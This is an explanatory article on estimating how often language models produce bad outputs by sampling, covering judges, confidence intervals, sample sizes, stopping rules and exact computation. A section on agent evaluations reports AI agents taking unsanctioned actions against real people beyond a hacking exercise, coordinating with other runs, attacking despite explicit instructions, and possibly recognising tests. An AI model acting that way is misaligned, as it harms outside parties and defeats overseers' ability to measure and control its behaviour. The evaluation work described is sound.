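# Estimating by sampling how often a language model produces bad outputs, and what it costs to do so throughout training

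## What is being estimated, and how sampling estimates it

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question or an instruction one small piece at a time, choosing each piece partly at random. The same question can therefore get a harmless reply a thousand times and a harmful one on the next try. Developers and outside evaluators want to know how often that happens, and they usually find out by asking the question many times and counting the bad replies. A precise estimate requires a very large number of replies when a bad one turns up once in a million tries. Tracking the frequency through training requires even more, because each version of the model needs its own count.

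### How a language model writes

The pieces are tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments because it needs little compute, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Google's Gemma-2 has 256,000.

The prompt is the text that the model has to answer or continue. At each step, the model takes in the prompt and everything written so far, and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit. The complete text is one output. For an agent, meaning a model that also runs code or operates other software, one output is everything the agent did in one complete run.

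The probability of a whole output y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens in place:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

In principle, we could calculate the probability of a bad output without sampling, by listing every possible output and adding up the probabilities of the bad ones. But the list would be too long. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calculates that GPT-2 Small can write about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of only ten tokens.

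The operator can also change the probabilities before the draw. The most common setting for this is the temperature, T, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that at T = 1 the model gives one token 99% and another 1%. At T = 0.5 the second token's share falls to about 0.01%, and at T = 2 it grows to about 9%. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding.

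### What counts as bad, and the two rates

A judge decides which outputs are bad. It can be a list of forbidden words, a statistical classifier with a threshold, or another language model. One of the judges that Yang and colleagues used adds up a learned weight for each token and counts the output as bad if the resulting probability of profanity exceeds 0.999. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used a language model trained to grade replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. The threshold is part of the definition of a bad output, so changing it changes the probability being estimated, even if the model stays the same. The judge's mistakes also directly affect the estimate.

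With a judge in place, the per-prompt rate is the probability that one given prompt yields a bad output:

r(x) = the sum of p(y | x) over all outputs y that the judge classes as bad

Angell and colleagues call this quantity query-risk. The average rate is r(x) averaged over a stated distribution of prompts, such as the requests in a benchmark or the questions users send in a day. A prompt's query-risk can be very different from the average rate. Angell and colleagues estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 had a harm probability of 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ on a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. They then had another model reword the question 25 times, without trying to trick Phi-4, and the worst rewording had an estimated harm probability of 0.19. If half of all users typed the original question and half typed that rewording, the average rate would be close to 0.1, which is not the rate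 for either prompt. An average rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which prompts went into it.

The randomness can also come entirely from the choice of prompt. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study models under greedy decoding, so each prompt's rate of triggering the unwanted token is either 0 or 1. The small probabilities in their work, from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹, are averages of these rates over randomly drawn prompts.

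Both rates depend on the decoding settings, and the effect of temperature is hard to predict. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four freely downloadable models at four temperatures, five times each. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests on which the judge's five verdicts disagreed rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Temperature 0 means greedy decoding, which should produce no disagreement, and Larsen attributes the 5.1% to rounding in the graphics processors' arithmetic and to an inconsistent judge. Yet the share of outputs that fully complied with the request was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suspects that text sampled at that temperature is often too incoherent to be helpful. A rate measured at one temperature therefore can't be assumed to hold at another, so it should be reported with its decoding settings.

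The rate also depends on the version of the model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, in many small steps, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. The sequence of models from the first checkpoint to the last is the training trajectory. Each checkpoint has its own r(x) for every prompt. A bad behaviour may be common early in training and nearly absent at the end, or the reverse, and a count at the final checkpoint alone doesn't show how the rate changed.

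### Counting hits

Plain sampling works as follows. Fix the prompt, the decoding settings and the checkpoint. Generate n outputs independently of one another, run the judge on each, and call every output that it classes as bad a hit. With k hits, the estimate of the rate p is

p̂ = k / n

Score each output 1 if it is bad, which happens with probability p, and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the mean score of n independent outputs, and on average it equals p. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is √(p(1−p)/n), because a single score has variance p(1−p) and averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. The same formulas hold for the average rate across prompts if each output comes from a freshly drawn prompt. Several outputs from one prompt share that prompt's rate, so they are not independent evidence about the average. A sampling plan that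 reuses prompts must therefore also set how to split its budget between prompts and outputs per prompt.

For rare outputs the bare standard error is a poor guide. An error of 0.0001 is negligible for a rate of 0.2 and hopeless for a rate of 0.00001. What matters is the relative standard error, the standard error divided by p:

√((1−p) / (np)) ≈ 1 / √(np)

The expected number of hits in the sample is np, so the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of hits. The thousands or millions of harmless outputs in between add almost nothing to the precision, though they still have to be generated. A relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 hits. That requires 10,000 outputs at a rate of 1 in 100, a million at 1 in 10,000, and 10¹¹ at 1 in a billion, a figure Yang and colleagues also give. Halving the error takes four times as many outputs, whatever the rate.

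Published reference rates can be based on few bad outputs even when the sample is large. Yang and colleagues drew 512,000 ten-token outputs from GPT-2 Small and found a profanity rate of 8.59 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 44 profane outputs and gives a relative standard error of 15%. With fifty-token outputs the rate was 1.44 × 10⁻³, so the same number of outputs contained about 737 profane ones and the relative standard error was below 4%. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) uses a reference sample of 1,048,576 outputs from a small model, in which the rate of toxic stories was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. That is 13 toxic stories, so the relative standard error is about 28%. If another method's estimate differs from such a reference by 20%, either could be wrong.

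### When no bad output turns up

If a model produces bad outputs at rate p, the chance that a sample of n outputs contains none of them is (1−p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of a thousand outputs contains no bad ones about 90% of the time. A sample of ten thousand contains one bad output on average, but still contains none 37% of the time. A sample with no bad outputs gives the estimate p̂ = 0, which is nearly useless by itself because a true rate of zero or 1 in 20,000 could easily produce it.

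A clean sample does rule out high rates. Ask how large p could be while a clean sample still had a 5% chance. Setting (1−p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this is close to 3/n. Statisticians call it the rule of three: no hits in n outputs gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. Ten thousand clean outputs support the claim that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, and nothing stronger. To push the bound down to one in a billion, an evaluator would need three billion clean outputs. (The 95% refers to the method. If the rate were above the bound, a clean sample would turn up less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of lying below the bound, which would also depend on what one believed beforehand.)

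Plain sampling also needs about 3/p outputs to reliably estimate just the order of magnitude of a probability p. Yang and colleagues computed how many outputs it needs for 95% of repeated estimates to land within a factor of ten of the truth. One of their test events is GPT-2 Small writing the words "the", "was" and "connect" in that order within ten tokens, which has a probability of 1.25 × 10⁻⁶. Estimating it takes 2,402,465 outputs, which contain three hits on average, and their other events of this kind also require an average of three hits. When a sample is expected to hold three hits, even one hit puts the estimate within a factor of ten, so practically the only way to fail is to find none. With n outputs, the chance of finding none drops to 5% at np = 3.

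### Error bars near zero

An estimate needs an interval around it, but the textbook interval fails when bad outputs are rare. This normal interval is p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from p̂ because p is unknown. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent samples approximately follows a bell curve. With no hits, the computed standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0, which would mean that the model never fails. With one, two or three hits, the lower end of the interval is negative, which is impossible for a probability.

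Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated evaluations with true rates anywhere between 0 and 1. At 100 data points, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The paper's full title limits its warning to evaluations with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints". For rare outputs, however, the intervals can fail at much larger sample sizes, because the normal approximation is poor when a sample is expected to contain few hits. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, 37% of samples of 100,000 outputs contain no hits. In those samples the interval is the single point 0, which excludes the true rate, so the intervals' coverage cannot exceed 63%.

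The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this by working directly with the binomial distribution, the exact distribution of the number of hits. It keeps every rate under which a count as low as the observed one, or as high, would have at least a 2.5% chance. With no hits its upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), as *Scoring What Matters* (2026) also gives it. That comes to about 3.7/n, a little above 3/n because this interval reserves half of its 5% for errors on the other side. Angell and colleagues apply it to one of their own reference values, an estimate of 10⁻³ from 10,000 outputs, which is ten hits. The interval runs from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. (The paper prints the upper end as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, an obvious slip, since that is below the estimate.)

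Bowyer and colleagues find Clopper–Pearson wider than necessary and prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well at small counts, or a Bayesian interval. A Bayesian interval that starts with all rates equally likely and leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end has a lower end slightly above zero even after a sample with no bad outputs, so it excludes the possibility that the model never fails. For safety work, an interval that is too wide seems better than one that is too narrow, and the intervals differ little.

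The other common method is the bootstrap, which draws new samples of size n from the observed outputs with replacement, recomputes the estimate for each, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. It is useful for quantities that are more complicated than a proportion and have no exact formula. But if the observed sample contains no bad outputs, neither does any resample, so the interval shrinks to the single point 0, as the normal interval does. The table gives the 95% intervals for a sample of 10,000 outputs, in bad outputs per 10,000.

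| Method | No hits | 2 hits | 10 hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 to 0 | −0.8 to 4.8 | 3.8 to 16.2 |
| Bootstrap | 0 to 0 | 0 to 5 | 4 to 17 |
| Wilson | 0 to 3.8 | 0.5 to 7.3 | 5.4 to 18.4 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 to 3.7 | 0.2 to 7.2 | 4.8 to 18.4 |

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) proposes repairing the bootstrap by adding one invented hit and one invented miss to the data before resampling. For 10,000 outputs with no hits, this gives a sensible upper end of about 3 in 10,000. Anglin's simulations used samples of 10 to 250 and proportions between 0.5 and 0.95, so they offer no direct evidence about rates of 1 in 10,000. An exact interval is available for a simple proportion of hits, so there is little reason to risk using the repaired bootstrap there.

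### Generating a text and scoring a text

Apart from the judge's own work, nearly all the computing in this field goes into generating outputs and scoring texts, and generating takes many more runs of the model. An output of L tokens takes L runs, one after another, because the model cannot compute the probabilities for the fifth token until the software has drawn the fourth. Scoring means computing the probability that a model gives to an existing text. Because all the tokens are known in advance, the model can process every position at once in a single run, called a forward pass. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the text.

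In one set of experiments, Yang and colleagues counted 22.57 million forward passes for generation and 1.63 million for scoring, each on a batch of 128 texts, even though they scored every batch twice, under two different models. Their outputs were at most fifty tokens long, and the gap widens with length. Generation also takes longer than scoring, but counting passes exaggerates the difference in arithmetic, because a scoring pass processes the whole text while a generating step can reuse stored results and process only the newest token.

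On one Nvidia A100, a graphics processor for data centres, Yang and colleagues measured 0.0046 seconds per ten-token output from GPT-2 Small, 0.0138 for thirty tokens and 0.0230 for fifty, so the time grows in proportion to the length. With ten-token outputs, the 10,000 needed for a rate of 1 in 100 take 46 seconds, and the million needed for a rate of 1 in 10,000 take an hour and a quarter. The 10¹¹ needed for a rate of one in a billion would take more than 14 years. With the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2, still small by current standards, they would take about 159 years for one prompt at one checkpoint.

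## Ten thousand outputs per question: choosing the sample size

Many safety tests ask a model each question only once or a few times. Angell and colleagues asked five models 313 questions, sampling 10,000 outputs per question from each model at temperature 1. The questions come from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, such as one for an email that would trick people into revealing their banking details. The researchers chose models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests, and they used no jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past a model's safety training. One output contained a warning that making a fake passport is illegal, followed by the general steps for making one. It scored 0.75, just enough to count as harmful.

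They also generated one greedy output per question, as someone might in a quick test. The table gives the share of questions that led to at least one harmful output.

| Model | One greedy output | 10,000 sampled outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The greedy column has too few harmful outputs to rank the last four models, since 1.6% of 313 questions is five questions, 1.0% is three and 0.3% is one. Even a ranking that isn't due to chance can depend on the number of outputs. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful outputs on fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 outputs per question. In a smaller check on 100 of the questions, with 100 outputs each, Llama gave harmful outputs on 11% of the questions and Qwen on 17%. That gap has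 a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so it could easily be due to which questions were chosen. The ten-point gap in the other direction at 10,000 outputs has a standard error below 4 points, so it is much less likely to be due to chance.

### What "at least one harmful output" means

A question counts towards the right-hand column if at least one of its 10,000 outputs was harmful. The chance of that is about 10% for a question whose rate of harmful outputs is 1 in 100,000, 63% at 1 in 10,000, and nearly 100% at 1 in 1,000. The column therefore gives roughly the share of questions with a rate above 1 in 10,000. It isn't the probability that a user gets a harmful reply, and it would rise if the researchers drew more outputs.

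This also explains how the ranking of two models can reverse as the number of outputs per question grows. Suppose one model gives a harmful reply 10% of the time on one question in ten and never on the others, while a second gives one 0.01% of the time on every question. The first model's average rate is 1%, a hundred times the second's, so it looks far worse with one output per question. With 10,000 outputs per question, the first has harmful outputs on 10% of the questions and the second on 63%. Someone concerned with how many harmful replies users will receive should prefer the second model, but someone worried about an attacker who can ask the same question thousands of times might prefer the first.

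The two columns differ in decoding as well as in the number of outputs, so part of the jump could come from switching from greedy decoding to temperature 1. But the share also rose steadily as the researchers drew more outputs at the same temperature, so the number of outputs clearly matters.

A bigger worry is that the judge will flag harmless outputs, because with 10,000 outputs per question even a very low rate of false alarms matters. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 50,000. It would then flag at least one of 10,000 harmless outputs 18% of the time, which would be enough to account for Olmo-3-7B's entire 17.9%. To account for Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0%, it would have to flag about one harmless output in 7,400. The judge may well make more mistakes on one model's text than on another's, so false alarms could also distort the ranking. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that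 judges of this kind are fallible. A person could check the Olmo figure fairly quickly by reading the flagged outputs on the roughly 56 questions that had any.

Questions with no bad outputs in the sample aren't necessarily safe. If all 313 questions produced bad outputs at a rate of 3 in 10,000, about 16 of them would show none in 10,000 samples.

### More prompts or more outputs per prompt?

An evaluator who can afford a million outputs could ask a million different questions once, or a hundred questions 10,000 times each. Suppose the evaluator draws m prompts at random from the distribution of interest, generates k outputs for each, and takes the overall share of hits as the estimate of the average rate. Write pᵢ for the rate of prompt i. The estimate can miss because the m prompts happen to be riskier or safer than average, and because k outputs don't reveal each prompt's rate exactly.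 The two errors are independent, so their variances add up:

variance of the estimate = (variance of pᵢ between prompts) / m + (mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / (mk)

If the budget fixes the total number of outputs, mk, the second term stays the same and the first shrinks as m grows. The best way to estimate the average rate is therefore to sample one output per prompt from as many prompts as possible.

The loss from reusing prompts has a simple form. Let μ be the average rate, and let ρ be the variance between prompts divided by μ(1 − μ). This ratio is 0 if all prompts have the same rate and 1 if every prompt either always or never yields a bad output. The variance is then μ(1 − μ)/(mk), which is what mk independent outputs would give, multiplied by

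1 + (k − 1)ρ

Statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of outputs by it gives the number of independent outputs that would be equally informative.

Suppose 1 prompt in 100 yields a bad output 10% of the time and the other 99 never do. The average rate is then 1 in 1,000, and ρ is about 0.099. The results below are for 10,000 outputs.

| Prompts | Outputs per prompt | Design effect | Relative standard error |
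|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.9 | 43% |
| 100 | 100 | 10.8 | 104% |
| 20 | 500 | 50.5 | 224% |

Taking 100 outputs from each of 100 prompts gives 10,000 outputs, but they estimate the rate of bad outputs about as precisely as 925 independent outputs would. This is because only one prompt in a hundred is dangerous, so 37% of random sets of 100 prompts contain none. With such a set, the evaluator sees no bad outputs, however many are sampled from each prompt.

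The number of prompts can be small in practice. Angell and colleagues used 20 leading questions for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 20 for hallucination (making up facts), with 10,000 outputs per question for their reference values. That was enough to test a way of estimating per-prompt rates with less compute, but an average over 20 questions would be a poor estimate of how often a model is sycophantic in general.

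Error bars also have to account for the grouping of outputs by prompt. The usual formula for n independent outputs ignores the design effect, so it gives a standard error that is too small. A simple remedy is to compute the share of hits for each prompt, take the standard deviation of those m shares, and divide it by √m. Another is a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts, each with all its outputs. Neither works well when only one or two prompts have produced any hits, because the data then provide little information about how much the prompts differ.

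One output per prompt is the best plan only if a new prompt costs about as much as another output. Sometimes a person has to write each prompt or set up a test environment for it. If a new prompt costs c times as much as an output, the variance for a given budget is lowest at

k = √(c × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

In the example above, when a prompt costs ten times as much as an output, it is best to draw nine or ten outputs per prompt.

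If someone only wants to know the average rate on the 313 StrongREJECT questions, and asks all of them, the variance between prompts doesn't contribute to the error. The 3.13 million outputs per model then give a very precise average, but that precision doesn't extend to harmful questions that aren't on the list.

Only the outputs from a given prompt count towards the estimate of that prompt's rate. Even 10,000 outputs per prompt give a relative standard error of 32% at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 100% at 1 in 10,000. If 1% of all outputs are bad, every prompt could have a 1% rate, or 1% of the prompts could have a 100% rate, and one output per prompt can't distinguish the two cases. The first case calls for a change to the model's general behaviour, while the second might need a fix for one topic. Two outputs per prompt help to distinguish them, because the chance that both are bad is 1 in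 10,000 in the first case and 1 in 100 in the second.

The wording of a question also affects whether sampling finds a harmful output. Angell and colleagues compared 100 questions with the worst of 25 rewordings of each, drawing 100 outputs from each version. The share of questions with at least one harmful output rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. Finding the worst rewording took 500 samples for each of the 25, or 12,500 per question, so this method still required thousands of outputs per question.

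### Detecting, measuring and comparing

The right sample size depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Suppose each output has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing a behaviour, independently of the others.

| Aim | Outputs needed |
|---|---|
| See it at least once, with 95% probability | 3,000 |
| Measure its rate with a 10% relative standard error | 100,000 |
| Tell it apart from a rate half as large | 47,000 from each model |
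| Tell it apart from a rate 10% smaller | 1.5 million from each model |

All these numbers grow in proportion as the behaviour gets rarer. At 1 in 100,000, they are a hundred times larger.

The first two rows apply the earlier rules of about 3/p outputs for detection and about 100 hits for a 10% error. The evaluator doesn't know p beforehand, so for detection they set it to the lowest rate that would matter. A single genuine hit proves that the model can produce the behaviour.

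The calculation for comparing two models is a little longer. If their rates are p₁ and p₂ and each produces n outputs, the difference between the two observed shares has a variance of [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n. A test at the 5% level declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, so it gives a false alarm 5% of the time if the models are equal. The evaluator also wants the test to succeed when the difference is real. For it to succeed 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving for n gives

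n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, the first factor is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.0015 and the denominator is 0.00000025. This gives about 47,000 outputs from each model, which would include about 47 bad outputs from one and 24 from the other. If both evaluations reuse prompts, a design effect applies here as well. Asking both models the same questions removes part of this effect, because a question likely to produce a bad output from one model is often likely to produce one from the other.

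A sample large enough to detect bad outputs can be far too small to compare how often two models produce them. With 3,000 outputs each, the two models in this example would average 3 and 1.5 bad outputs. In about a third of such comparisons, the model with twice the rate would produce no more bad outputs than the other. An evaluator who found two bad outputs from the old version of a model and one from the new could easily report an improvement that didn't exist.

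### When to stop sampling

Most of these sample sizes depend on p, which is the very thing the evaluator is trying to find out. One way round this is to fix the number of hits in advance and keep sampling until they have turned up. If the h-th hit arrives at output number N, the estimate is

p̂ = (h − 1)/(N − 1)

Subtracting one makes the estimate correct on average. Without the subtraction, h/N is too high on average because the sample always ends on a hit. The average excess is about 11% with ten hits and 1% with 100, but it is much larger with one hit. For example, if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and many evaluators each stop at their first bad output and report 1/N, the average of their reports will be about seven times the true rate. This happens because a few of them get a hit very early and report a rate that is far too high.

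For a rare behaviour, the relative standard error of the corrected estimate is about 1/√(h − 2). A hundred hits therefore give about 10%, whether the rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. The evaluator doesn't know in advance how many outputs this will take, because the expected number is h/p and the rate p is unknown. A sensible plan also limits the number of outputs, for example by stopping at 100 hits or a million outputs, whichever comes first. If sampling reaches the limit first, the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is still valid, because the evaluator has found fewer than 100 hits in a full million outputs.

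Stopping when the result looks good is much worse. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model's rate of bad outputs is below 1 in 1,000, when it is exactly 1 in 1,000. The developer checks the share of bad outputs after every 1,000 outputs, up to 10,000, and stops as soon as it is below the target. This procedure produces a share below the target 75% of the time, and in two thirds of those cases the developer stops at the first or second check. With a fixed sample of 10,000 outputs, the share would be below the target 46% of the time. Every output in the report is real, but the developer has had up to ten chances to get a low share by luck.

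Starting again after a bad result has the same effect. A clean run of 3,000 outputs supports an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 because, if that were the true rate, such a run would happen only 5% of the time. But a team that discards each run containing a bad output and tries again, perhaps after a small change that doesn't lower the rate, has a 64% chance of getting a clean run within twenty attempts. The clean run is weak evidence unless the report also gives the number of failed runs.

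Comparisons between models have this problem too. If an evaluator tests for a difference at the 5% level at ten equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%. The evaluator can still test early by using a stricter threshold each time. Testing ten times at the 0.5% level keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5%, though detecting a real difference then takes more outputs. Whether or not they test early, evaluators have to set the stopping rule before generating any outputs.

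### The floor set by the judge

More samples reduce the random error of an estimate. They don't reduce the judge's errors, and for rare behaviour those can be larger than the rate itself. Let s be the share of bad outputs that the judge catches and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. The share of hits then tends towards

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, and the judge catches every bad output but also flags 1 harmless output in 1,000. The measured rate would be 0.0001 + 0.0009999, or about 0.0011, which is eleven times too high. A sample of ten thousand outputs would contain about eleven flagged outputs, of which about one would actually be bad. A sample of a million would contain about 1,100 flagged outputs, and the 95% interval would be narrow, from roughly 0.00104 to 0.00117, but would exclude the true rate.

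In principle, the evaluator can subtract the false alarms by rearranging the formula to p = (measured rate − f)/(s − f). But f is ten times p in this example, so a 10% error in f is as large as p itself. To keep the resulting error in p to about 10%, the evaluator would have to know f to within 1%. This takes 10,000 false alarms, and therefore ten million outputs that someone has already verified as harmless, and an evaluator who had those wouldn't need the correction.

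It's much easier to have people recheck only the outputs the judge flagged. In the million-output example, they would read 1,100 texts and find that about 100 are genuinely bad, which gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. If that is too much work, they could read a random 200 of the flagged outputs for a rough estimate. About 9% of those would be genuinely bad, with a standard error of 2 percentage points.

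For the same reason, rechecking doesn't find the bad outputs that the judge missed. If the judge catches only half of the bad outputs, the estimated rate after rechecking is 1 in 20,000, half the true rate. The other half are among the 999,000 outputs that nobody read, at a rate of about 1 in 20,000. A person would have to read 60,000 of those to have a 95% chance of finding one. Misses probably aren't spread evenly, though. With a graded judge, one could start with the outputs just below the threshold, such as those that StrongREJECT's judge scores at 0.5. Lowering the threshold for the first pass and letting people make the final decision works the same way but requires more reading. Neither helps with a harmful output that the judge scores as entirely harmless, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that evades detection.

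People make mistakes too, and two readers can disagree about whether a vague answer is harmful. If readers know that the judge flagged every output they see, they may agree with it too readily. Mixing in some unflagged outputs, without identifying them, guards against that.

### A hundred and twenty-two agent runs

All of this assumes that another thousand outputs are affordable. For agents, one output can be a long series of actions on a network of virtual machines, so samples are small. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, faced this problem in July 2026, after giving agents a hacking challenge on simulated company networks with access to the real internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, 10 of 122 runs included actions that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations. The institute catalogued 19 such actions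 and found no resulting real-world harm.

Ten out of 122 runs is 8.2%, and the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 4% to 15%. Reaching a relative standard error of 10% at this rate would take about 1,100 runs, nine times as many. The pooled figure also covers seven models, but Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two.

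| Models | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 0.1% to 15% |
| The other five together | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 4% to 15% |

The 8.2% is an average over the mix of models AISI happened to test, and it would have been higher with more runs of Mythos 5 and fewer of the others. The last five models had about nine runs each, so any one of them could have produced no bad outputs and still have a true rate of 20% or 30%.

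Even these wide intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume that the runs were independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. One bad run therefore made others more likely. The true design effect is unknown, but if it were 2, the 122 runs would provide only as much information as 61 independent runs, and the interval would widen to about 3% to 18%. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that OpenAI found similar contact between separate runs in its own training and warned that it can undermine the assumption that examples are independent.

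The runs also differed in ways that affect the rate. In some, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the permitted scope. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards such behaviour, though some agents acted this way even when they had everything they needed. An alert about unusual network traffic led to the discovery, and AISI terminated all the evaluation runs within an hour. Stopping because of a hit tends to make the observed share too high, while cutting off unfinished runs tends to make it too low, since those agents had less time to do anything wrong. The figure is therefore a weak estimate of how often the behaviour occurs, though ten runs are ample proof that it does. AISI cautions that it can't yet say how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

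When new runs are expensive, evaluators can search old ones. AISI has since scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. For a scan of that size, it would work well to have a judge flag transcripts for people to read, because one false alarm per thousand would leave only about 40 to check. But the transcripts come from other evaluations, so they can't simply be added to the 122 runs.

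Simulation is another way to get more runs. For AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 scenarios in which another AI model simulated the results of the agent's actions, so nothing reached the real internet. They measured the share of runs in which the agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. It was 60% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.3% for the later Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, also from Anthropic. A share of 0.3% requires roughly 300 runs or more, so each scenario must have been used several times, and a design effect applies.

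Mythos 5's rate of 60% is far above the 9 in 43 (about 21%) in the original runs, even though the simulated study counted a narrower kind of misconduct. But the situations differed, because each simulated run started with a summary of failed attempts at the challenge, which may make an agent more likely to try something illegitimate. The 60% is an average over these 100 scenarios, and there is no reason to expect the same rate in others.

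In a smaller experiment based on the original incident, Järviniemi and colleagues added many details to Mythos 5's working notes indicating that its target was a real person, together with an explicit instruction not to attack. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The 95% interval for the attack rate is about 3% to 31%, which is too wide to be of much use as an estimate. Three attacks are still enough to show a problem, since the instruction should have prevented all of them.

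A larger sample also wouldn't show whether the simulated rates hold outside the simulation. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% rate may not carry over to a real network. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) was being tested, whereas Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models' lower rates could therefore reflect better behaviour or better recognition of tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell which.

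## A small training run in which the probability was calculated exactly

If outputs are short enough, a computer can calculate the probability of a bad one exactly, without sampling. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) did this throughout a training run. They wanted to show that a common kind of training soon stops making bad outputs much rarer, and to test a remedy.

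The researchers trained DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2 Small, on a single prompt, "This man is a", and let it write at most two tokens. An output counted as bad if it contained any of 19 hand-picked tokens, mostly swear words. The reward in training was the score from a toxicity classifier, a program that scores text higher the less toxic it seems. The training didn't use the list of bad tokens.

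### Adding up every bad output

Running the model once on the prompt gives the probability of every possible first token. Adding the probabilities of the 19 listed bad tokens gives the probability that the output starts with one of them, and any output that does is bad whatever comes next.

That leaves the outputs with a harmless first token and a bad second one. For each harmless first token h, the model runs once on the prompt followed by h. This gives the probabilities of all possible second tokens, and the computer again adds up the 19 listed ones. The total is

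P(bad) = P(bad first token) + the sum, over all harmless h, of P(h) × P(bad second token | h)

Suppose the first token is bad with probability 0.0002, the model starts with "good" 1% of the time, and a swear word follows "good" 0.1% of the time. Then "good" adds 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 to the total probability of a bad output, and every other harmless first token adds its own term.

With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the calculation takes 50,239 runs of the model, one for the prompt and one for each harmless first token. There are about 2.5 billion possible two-token outputs, but each run gives the probability of every possible next token, so the outputs don't have to be checked one by one. The result has no sampling error. With plain sampling, the same number of runs would generate about 25,000 outputs. If 1 in 100,000 outputs were bad, a sample of that size would contain no bad outputs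 78% of the time.

The method becomes impractical at the third token, because the model would have to run once for every pair of harmless tokens, or about 2.5 billion times. Yang and colleagues' timings for GPT-2 Small work out to about 0.00046 seconds per token. At that speed, the calculation takes 23 seconds for two-token outputs, 13 days for three tokens and about 1,800 years for four, and it has to be repeated for every checkpoint. DistilGPT2 is faster, but not by enough to make the calculation practical for three or more tokens.

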